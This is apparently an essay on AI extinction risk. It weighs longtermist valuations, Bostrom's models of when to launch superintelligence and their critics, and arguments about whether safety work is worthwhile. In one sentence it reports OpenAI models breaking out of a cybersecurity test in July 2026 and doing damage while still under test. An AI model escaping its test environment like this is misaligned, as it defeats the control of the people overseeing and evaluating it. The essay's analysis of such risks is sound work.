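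Yetter-Chappell is right about how expected value works, and Thorstad is right that the number needs support. History provides some. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries, and with an extinction risk of even 0.1% a century, it would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving this long. So the present danger is very unusual if it is as great as Ord believes. A fall to 0.01% a century would return the risk to about Ord's figure for natural disasters. That is still a large fall, and humanity can't forget how to make weapons, but it is less extraordinary than a fall to one in a million. A 1% chance of this smaller fall seems, if anything, too low.

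Uncertainty about the later risk also strengthens the case for prevention. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's 0.1% a year was too high by a factor of at least ten. If we don't know which of two risks is correct, the lower one contributes most of the future's average value. For example, if the risk in later centuries is equally likely to be a constant 20% or 0.1% per century, the future after this century is worth 4v or 999v, an average of about 500v. Using the average risk of about 10% instead would wrongly give only 9v.

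### Events that wipe out the difference

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models the same problem differently. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney asks whether later events will erase those effects. If people prevent an extinction now and a war kills everyone in 50,000 years, preventing the extinction makes no difference after the war. It also stops making a difference once another intelligent species would have evolved and taken humanity's place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event *exogenous nullifying events*. If they occur at a rate of r per year, the chance that a difference remains after t years is e^(−rt).

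He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to buy 10,000 years of healthy life through public health programs. The other is to reduce existential risk over the next thousand years. He assumes very cautiously that devoting all human labor to this for a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so that $1 million raises it by about 2 × 10^−14. If people stay on Earth and go on producing six billion healthy years of life annually, the second option is worth roughly

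(2 × 10^−14) × (6 × 10^9) ÷ r healthy years

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, a very demanding condition. If people start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, r only has to be below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Thorstad objects that settlers would probably stop to fill each new planet before moving on. If they took a thousand years to advance five light years, r would have to be almost ten times lower.

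The end of the universe barely affects these comparisons. If people settle space, Tarsney stops the calculation when the last stars die, 10^14 years from now, but he finds that stopping it at any point after 100 million years would almost never change which option is worth more. The cut-off matters more if people stay on Earth, where he assumes they have 500 million years. With that limit, reducing existential risk would be worth only six times as much as the health programs, even if no later disaster ever happened.

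Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to reducing existential risk. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement, and the Earth eventually held a hundred times as much value as it does now, reducing existential risk would still be worth more than the health programs with r as high as 0.6% a year, even if people never left Earth. Without those changes, a small chance of a stable future in space is enough to favor reducing existential risk. If there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle space and, if they do, one in a thousand that r is no more than one in a million, those chances alone make reducing existential risk about 47 times as valuable as the health programs.

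Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it makes what people should do depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. The worry is fair for a donor with $1 million, but it applies much less to a government or a leading AI company, whose decisions might change the chance of catastrophe by a whole percentage point. He tentatively advises planning for thousands or millions of years instead of billions or trillions, and an AI catastrophe in the next decade would be a disaster on any of those scales.

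### Does preventing extinction only postpone it?

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more radical position. He agrees that the future may be astronomically valuable but doubts that reducing near-term extinction risk does much to secure it. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a May 2025 discussion of Thorstad's work, he argues that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it until 2026. In his view, reducing the probability of immediate extinction mostly raises the probability of futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which everyone dies a little later, and hardly raises the probability that people settle the universe.

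Humanity can't reach the distant future without surviving the near future. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is the chance of surviving the first year, multiplied by the chance of surviving the second given that it survived the first, and so on. If the chance of surviving the first year rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the later chances stay the same, the chance of lasting a thousand years rises by 10%. Preventing a catastrophe this year would leave that chance unchanged only if it made later years more dangerous by exactly enough to cancel the gain.

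The same reasoning applies in medicine. If a patient has a 10% chance of dying in an operation and can expect another forty years of life if she survives, a surgeon who removes that risk adds four years to her life expectancy. That is a substantial benefit, even though she will eventually die of something else.

Still, Grilo's description fits some ways of reducing AI risk, such as a pause in which researchers learn nothing about making the system safe. He also makes a good point when he says he knows of no model, as opposed to a guess, that shows how lowering the risk of extinction soon raises the chance of lasting safety. People who claim astronomical value for a particular project should be able to explain why its benefits will last.

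### If the value is not astronomical

Suppose Thorstad is right about everything, and a cut in this century's risk is worth only fv. A century of life for eight billion people is 800 billion years of life. Reducing the risk by one trillionth would then be worth less than one year, and Thorstad is right that helping a few people out of poverty could easily be better. But reducing it by a tenth would be worth 80 billion years.

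Experts think large reductions are possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts what would happen if organizations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to deal with AI risks. They estimated that these efforts would lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI by eight percentage points, to 9%, a reduction of nearly half. The survey asked about catastrophes, which need not cause extinction. But if the same proportion held for existential risk, and AI made up 60% of the total as Ord's figures imply, the gain would be 0.28v, equivalent to 28 years of life for everyone now alive.

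The population may also shrink without a disaster. Thorstad cites a projection that, if birth rates settle below the level needed to replace each generation, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. One reply in the forum discussion is that low birth rates will not last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Even if the projection is correct, extinction would still prevent several times as many lives as there are people alive today.

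Governments don't need to settle any of this before they act. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least five billion people. They put the chance of one over the next century at about 17%, or 1.85% a decade, based on Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war. On those figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

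They then consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

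1. A catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. A cut of 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. American agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million for each life saved, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
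3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

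Other disasters barely weaken this argument. Even if the chance of a global catastrophe is 17% a century, it is only about 7% in any forty-year period, so most people who escape an AI disaster could expect to live out most of their lives. Much of the package would also protect them from other disasters, such as pandemics and wars.

The weakest part is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement, not a measurement. Also, most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. But on the most cautious of these figures, that $10 billion would need to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by only about one in 50,000 to pay for itself, even counting just the benefits to Americans now alive.

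## If everyone alive will die anyway, is a dangerous AI gamble worth taking?

Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts the years of life that an AI disaster would take from people alive today. But nearly all of them will die within a century anyway, and many within a few decades. If superintelligence could cure aging, someone who cares only about people alive today might have good reason to build it soon, even at a considerable risk of killing them.

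*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines this question in detail, and its case for taking the gamble is more serious than Elon Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like surgery for severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but has only months to live without the operation and would gain many healthy years if it succeeded. He thinks this comparison fits better than the one critics have made to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

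Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, counting only people who are alive now. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). He calls this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

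Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching it, launching it now raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

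x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If the years after launch were also twice as good, it would be about 67%. At a 10% risk of killing everyone, close to Hubinger's estimate, a rise from 40 years to 44.5 would be enough.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares launching now with never launching. Humanity could also wait to launch until the risk is lower, as a heart patient might wait a year for a better surgeon.

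### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model therefore asks when to launch. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is p₀ today, and that safety research reduces it by a fraction g each year. If people launch after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × [1 − p₀(1 − g)^t]/m₁

years. The first part is the time that person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when

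t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If this gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

Waiting another year makes sense as long as it reduces the danger of the launch by more than it reduces people's chance of living to benefit. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so that a year's delay cuts it by 5 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay reduces people's chance of living to benefit by only about 1.25 points. The two reductions become equal when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

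| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
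| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A forum reader who reran the model found the error.)

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, people get most of the benefit of waiting within a year or two. If it hardly falls, they gain little by waiting and go on dying in the meantime. The longest delays make sense when the risk starts out high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to justify waiting.

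Even the best delay in this model can leave a high risk. If the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, at 50%.

### How firm are the numbers?

Bostrom then adjusts the model in three ways. One is to discount future years of life at 3% a year, so the centuries after a successful launch count for much less. At that rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth less than twice as much as 40, instead of 35 times as much, and the 97% threshold in the first model drops to about 44%.

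Next he supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. This favors launching earlier, because every year of delay postpones the better life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future also becomes a reason to hurry, since an impatient person wants the good years soon.

But even a wonderful future can justify only so much haste, because the better life would be after the launch, the more people would lose if the launch killed them. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, it would be wrong to launch immediately at any risk above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

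The third adjustment reflects that few people would flip a coin that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Bostrom takes the utility of x discounted, quality-adjusted years of life to be proportional to x^0.74, based on studies of people's preferences about length of life. Each extra year then adds less utility than the one before, so people have more reason to be careful with the years they already expect.

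| Assumptions, each added to those above | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years add less and less | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

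Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic result. The last column supports his conclusion, but in the middle column the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

Bostrom's result depends at least as much on his assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which he chose because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. With eight billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With the real death rate in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

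### Pausing just before the end

The models so far assume that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have the actual system, because they can then test it directly and use it in the research. In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk roughly in half.

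The best pause in this version is usually between a few months and a few years. Suppose the system is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause before full deployment is about nine months. At 50% it is 1.3 years, and at 95% it is five years.

If people can also speed up the earlier stage, Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to build the system as fast as possible and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ord's work on progress suggests the opposite order, with control first and building second.

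The advice depends on how large the burst of safety progress would be, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that people can safely study a dangerous system before they deploy it. The OpenAI models that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 are a reason to doubt this, because they did their damage while still being tested.

Another version of the model adds safety tests. Nobody knows the true risk at first, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. People launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the example where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. As Bostrom says, tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

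He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might impose it too early and find that nobody will agree to another when it is needed. Research might move to military programs or less cooperative countries. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that any lead is now only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his own models.

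### Who gains from an early launch?

The best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide, so for now they lose almost nothing by waiting. But if the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would do best with an immediate launch at any current risk up to about 50%.

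Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off, as many theories of justice do, strengthens the case for speed. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not survive a long delay. One objection is that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the young should get more weight, which would favor a later launch. Bostrom rejects this because people tend to find extra years less valuable when they come with illness and loneliness, and superintelligence is supposed to cure the illness. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

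He is persuasive about old age, but the argument about poverty depends on the models' assumption that everyone would get the same 1,400 years after a successful launch. One forum reader asked why we should expect that. Poor people often wait many years for medicines that rich people already have. If the same happened with a cure for aging, they would bear the full risk of the launch and might die before they benefited.

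The people who decide may also have their own interests. *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum post about the paper, points out that many Western politicians are old, which gives them an extra incentive to rush.

### Future generations and what people want

The paper shocked many people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds its conclusions reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation and then protects himself with "a kind of deniability clause", since Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future people for later.

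Bostrom answered similar complaints on the forum LessWrong, where he had posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He added that studying the parts separately is useful, and admitted that he might never get around to the other analysis.

Studying one view at a time is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom had already written several papers on the impersonal view. But in this paper he does not always keep to what follows *if* only existing people count. He states flatly that surgery is the right analogy. A reader who cares about future generations has no reason to accept that, because a patient who dies in surgery, unlike a humanity killed by AI, leaves other people behind.

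A reader who posts as habryka asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose each generation had been offered a gamble with a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. Accepting would have given it a life expectancy of 70 years, so on the first model it should have accepted. If earlier generations had done so, we would almost certainly not be here.

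Other critics argue that the paper misrepresents what even the people it counts care about. Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a calculation based on years and quality of life leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that he does discuss concern for family. He thinks that love for children and grandchildren, which favors waiting, and love for aging parents, which favors hurrying, roughly cancel out. He agreed that the analysis he had postponed should include the wish for the world to go on.

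Another reader tested how much that wish would matter by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the basic model gives a delay of eight months and a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and still expect to live for 1,008 years. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years. So the case for haste depends on people caring almost nothing about future generations.

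### A deal that kills most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A forum reader drew out a consequence that almost everyone would call monstrous. By the standard of the first model, killing 97% of people would be an improvement if the other 3% each gained 1,400 more years of life, because the average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40.

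The reader then compared this deal with a 97% risk of killing everybody. The average life expectancy is the same, but the deal is certain to leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the gamble is worse than the deal, and if they find the deal monstrous, they should find the gamble monstrous too.

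Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The first model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and the later ones add some of what it omits. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone.

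Bostrom is right that murder differs from launching a dangerous technology. But if it matters how people come to die, we can't decide whether to launch on life expectancy alone, and it should also matter whether the people facing the risk agreed to it.

### Did the patients agree?

Häggström's other main complaint is about consent. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, which Häggström finds "shockingly elitist".

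When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can help whoever makes the choice. He added that the processes that determine the outcome will probably not be fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people can nudge them.

That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but the analogy with surgery is still weak. A surgeon may not operate on a whole town just because the average resident would benefit, and most of the people the AI gamble would put at risk are not even ill. However, Häggström is only guessing about public opinion, and a majority vote would not satisfy everyone. If most people voted to wait, some patients who would gladly have taken the risk would die during the delay.

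Häggström and Kulveit also worry about how people will use the paper. Häggström says the thought of it in the hands of policymakers gives him nightmares, and Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery metaphor without the assumptions behind it. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon brought the abstract to a wider audience in a post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance", but someone who doesn't know the term could easily miss that it excludes everyone not yet born.

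### In defense of counting the living first

Some forum readers thought Bostrom was right to focus on people who already exist. One of them argued that if we give full weight to 10^23 potential people, the eight billion alive today count for almost nothing, and called this "a ghastly moral stance". This reader said that preventing a cure from being developed harms anyone whose life it would have saved, whatever we call it. Another reader replied that a factory harms you if its pollution gives you cancer, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering the cure does not.

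Defenders also doubted that most people care much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

It is reasonable not to let the interests of hypothetical people override those of the living. But we can still give future people some weight, and the sacrifice of a tenth shows how much even a little weight can change. People who have few children can also be horrified at the thought that there will be no more. The reader who made the case for the living admitted that his support for speeding up depends largely on the risk being low, and Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether it is.

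Even someone who cares only about people alive today has to consider ways of helping them other than building superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that medicine might slow aging without it. If medicine cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would at today's rate of aging. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change the answer more than almost anything else. Bostrom replied that progress against aging has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

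In Bostrom's models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Another reader, cousin_it, feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some launches led to very long and miserable lives, a gamble that looks good in the models could be terrible for people alive today.

### Is this an argument for relaxing?

Bostrom's argument doesn't support indifference, because it assumes that the deaths of people now alive matter a great deal. It also has nothing to do with the end of the universe. And it works only on the person-affecting view, since Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed when he counted future generations in his 2003 argument.

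For people who accept that view, the argument supports choosing the launch time deliberately and working on safety until then. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, so it is not a case for letting the companies launch whenever they are ready.

His basic timing model also shows how much people alive today could gain from better safety research. Suppose the risk now is 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, and the average person can expect to live for another 700 years. If research halves the risk each year, the best choice is to wait almost four years, and life expectancy rises to about 1,230 years. Someone who cares only about living as long as possible would therefore have a strong reason to help speed up that research.

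## If no one can control the outcome, is it rational to relax?

Bostrom's models are for someone who can choose when to launch superintelligence, and hardly anyone can. A nurse who hears that AI might kill everyone within ten years could answer that a few companies and governments will decide what happens, so there is no point in worrying about it or trying to change it. People have argued like this for more than two thousand years, usually about illness.

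### The Idle Argument

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (*On Fate*), a dialogue from 44 BC, discusses what Greek philosophers called the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything:

1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
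3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

It takes some thought to see what is wrong with the argument, and anyone who believes in fate seems committed to all three premises. Lexitechnia's *The Lazy Argument*, a blog post about the passage, nevertheless introduces it with another of Cicero's remarks, that nothing is so absurd that some philosopher hasn't said it.

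Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, did believe in fate, so he could not deny the third premise. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". He pointed out that even if King Laius is fated to have a son called Oedipus, he won't have him without sleeping with a woman, and even if the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he can't do so without an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you called.

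*Fatalism* is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Chrysippus's reply shows that a person can think the whole future is settled without being a fatalist, because that future includes what people do. If humanity is going to survive advanced AI, that may be because engineers will find a dangerous flaw in time or governments will agree on a treaty.

Cicero set the conversation in the months after Julius Caesar's murder, when he and his friend Hirtius spent most of their time looking for ways to keep the peace. They failed, and both died violently the following year. But a failed attempt can still have been worth making if it had a reasonable chance of success.

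### When effort is worth its cost

The modern version of the argument doesn't mention fate. Either AI will kill everyone or it won't. If it will, any effort to prevent it is wasted, and if it won't, the effort is unnecessary. Let L be the loss from the disaster and c the cost of the effort:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −L − c | −c |
| Relax | −L | 0 |

Relaxing is better by c in both columns. Decision theorists say relaxing *dominates* acting, meaning it is better whatever happens. But this is a good reason to relax only if acting doesn't affect which column we end up in. Without that condition, the same table would prove that nobody should go to an air-raid shelter or study for an exam.

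Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying without a doctor and a 10% chance with one. Death counts as −100 and the doctor's fee as −1. The expected value of relaxing is −50, while the expected value of calling the doctor is −10 − 1, or −11. Calling the doctor is far better, even though it is worse by 1 in each column. In general, acting is better when

(probability of disaster if you relax − probability of disaster if you act) × L > c

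In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes how his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its advisory panel, although he is not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

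This means a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8 billion is 8 million. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save 800,000 lives in expectation. On either reading, the break-even reduction in risk is very small. The earlier figures were $100 to save a year of life through the best health charities, and 50 lost years for each person alive if humanity goes extinct. At those figures, an institute that spent $10 million a year would do as much good as those charities if each year's work lowered the probability of extinction by one in four million.

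Nobody could measure a change that small, and Gowers's example is hypothetical. Tsimerman accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematics, especially in the short term.

Under the same rule, relaxing is sometimes right. Nothing anyone does can stop the asteroid in Scheffler's story, so trying would only waste effort. If an effort would make disaster more likely, people should drop it. And someone who could make only a tiny difference, at great personal sacrifice, may reasonably leave the work to others.

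But people can reach this conclusion too quickly if they confuse influence with control. A doctor can improve a patient's chances of recovery without controlling whether the patient recovers. If a million people each spent an hour campaigning for a treaty, and together lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save an expected eight lives per hour of campaigning, although each of them might feel that their hour had made no difference.

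Believing that you are helpless can also be convenient. Gowers admits that he avoided thinking about extinction because he feared discovering moral responsibilities he would rather not have. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk.

### Cowen's radical uncertainty

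Someone might accept the break-even rule and still doubt that anyone can use it, because nobody knows how AI will turn out. The economist Tyler Cowen argues from this uncertainty in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He points out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any idea what they would bring. The presses made the scientific revolution possible, but they also helped bring about religious wars and later printed the works of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that long discussions of the future make people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society would adapt.

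Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had concluded it will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, and that would not reassure us.

Alexander tries to strengthen Cowen's argument by suggesting that, because inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity, we should assume AI won't either unless we have strong evidence. But someone could choose different precedents. Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species appeared, and says that each one wiped out its predecessor. He oversimplifies human evolution, but he is right that anyone who relies on the record of inventions has to explain why AI is more like a printing press than a new species.

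Even if extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, its probability isn't necessarily about 1%, because the outcomes may not be equally probable. We could think up more harmless reasons for the starship's visit, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, but a longer list wouldn't make the ship any less likely to attack.

Alexander is also mistaken when he says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. We can't give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", since at most one of them can be true and the probabilities would add up to 150%. Ignorance by itself doesn't produce any particular probability, high or low. Alexander based his own estimate at the time, 33%, on his reasons for thinking AI dangerous.

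Cowen has a better argument. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American power and slow technological change is ending anyway, so we might as well gain something from the change. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that stopping AI would make the world safe. But even if we can't avoid advanced AI forever, it still makes sense to check its safety before we go ahead.

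Cowen also wrote on Marginal Revolution that he supports constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it. He wants people to "take the plunge", but he doesn't tell them to stop trying to make AI safer.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work might make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

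The argument about AI has the same structure. The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and they rely on four premises:

1. A failure will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work means that we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

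Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. They don't extend it to ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because sterilizing them doesn't help them become more dangerous. But they think the argument about AI is hard to answer, and they discuss three main replies.

The optimist denies the first premise and hopes that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible regulators, programmers and switches, which limits how reliable those measures can become. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, like hitting the center of a dartboard every time, while random uses of great power can do a lot of damage. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, chance would sometimes put the danger ahead.

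These are real difficulties, but they don't make failure certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 10% this decade and halves in each decade after that. The chance of never having a failure is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If human error keeps the risk above some minimum, there will eventually be a failure. But with a constant risk of one in 10,000 a decade, it would take 100,000 years on average, and the timing matters a great deal, as it does with the end of the universe.

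Others would accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. The philosophers reply that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but smoothing them out would take extraordinary precision. They concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped.

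The last reply is that the argument focuses too narrowly on the first failure. In the philosophers' own example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be much bigger, but you should obviously save it anyway. The philosophers answer that AI is different because we can't be sure that the final disaster will happen, and because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones.

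They are right that this is possible, but it also weakens their case. Suppose that an early accident would kill 10,000 people and has a probability q of shocking the world into preventing extinction. Safety work would avoid the accident and has a probability s of preventing extinction itself. If nothing else can prevent it, the expected deaths are

- without safety work: 10,000 + (1 − q) × 8 billion
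- with safety work: (1 − s) × 8 billion

The 10,000 deaths hardly affect the comparison, so safety work is better unless q is greater than s, meaning that people are more likely to avoid extinction by waiting for an accident to scare them than by working on safety. If q is 5% and s is 10%, safety work saves about 400 million lives in expectation.

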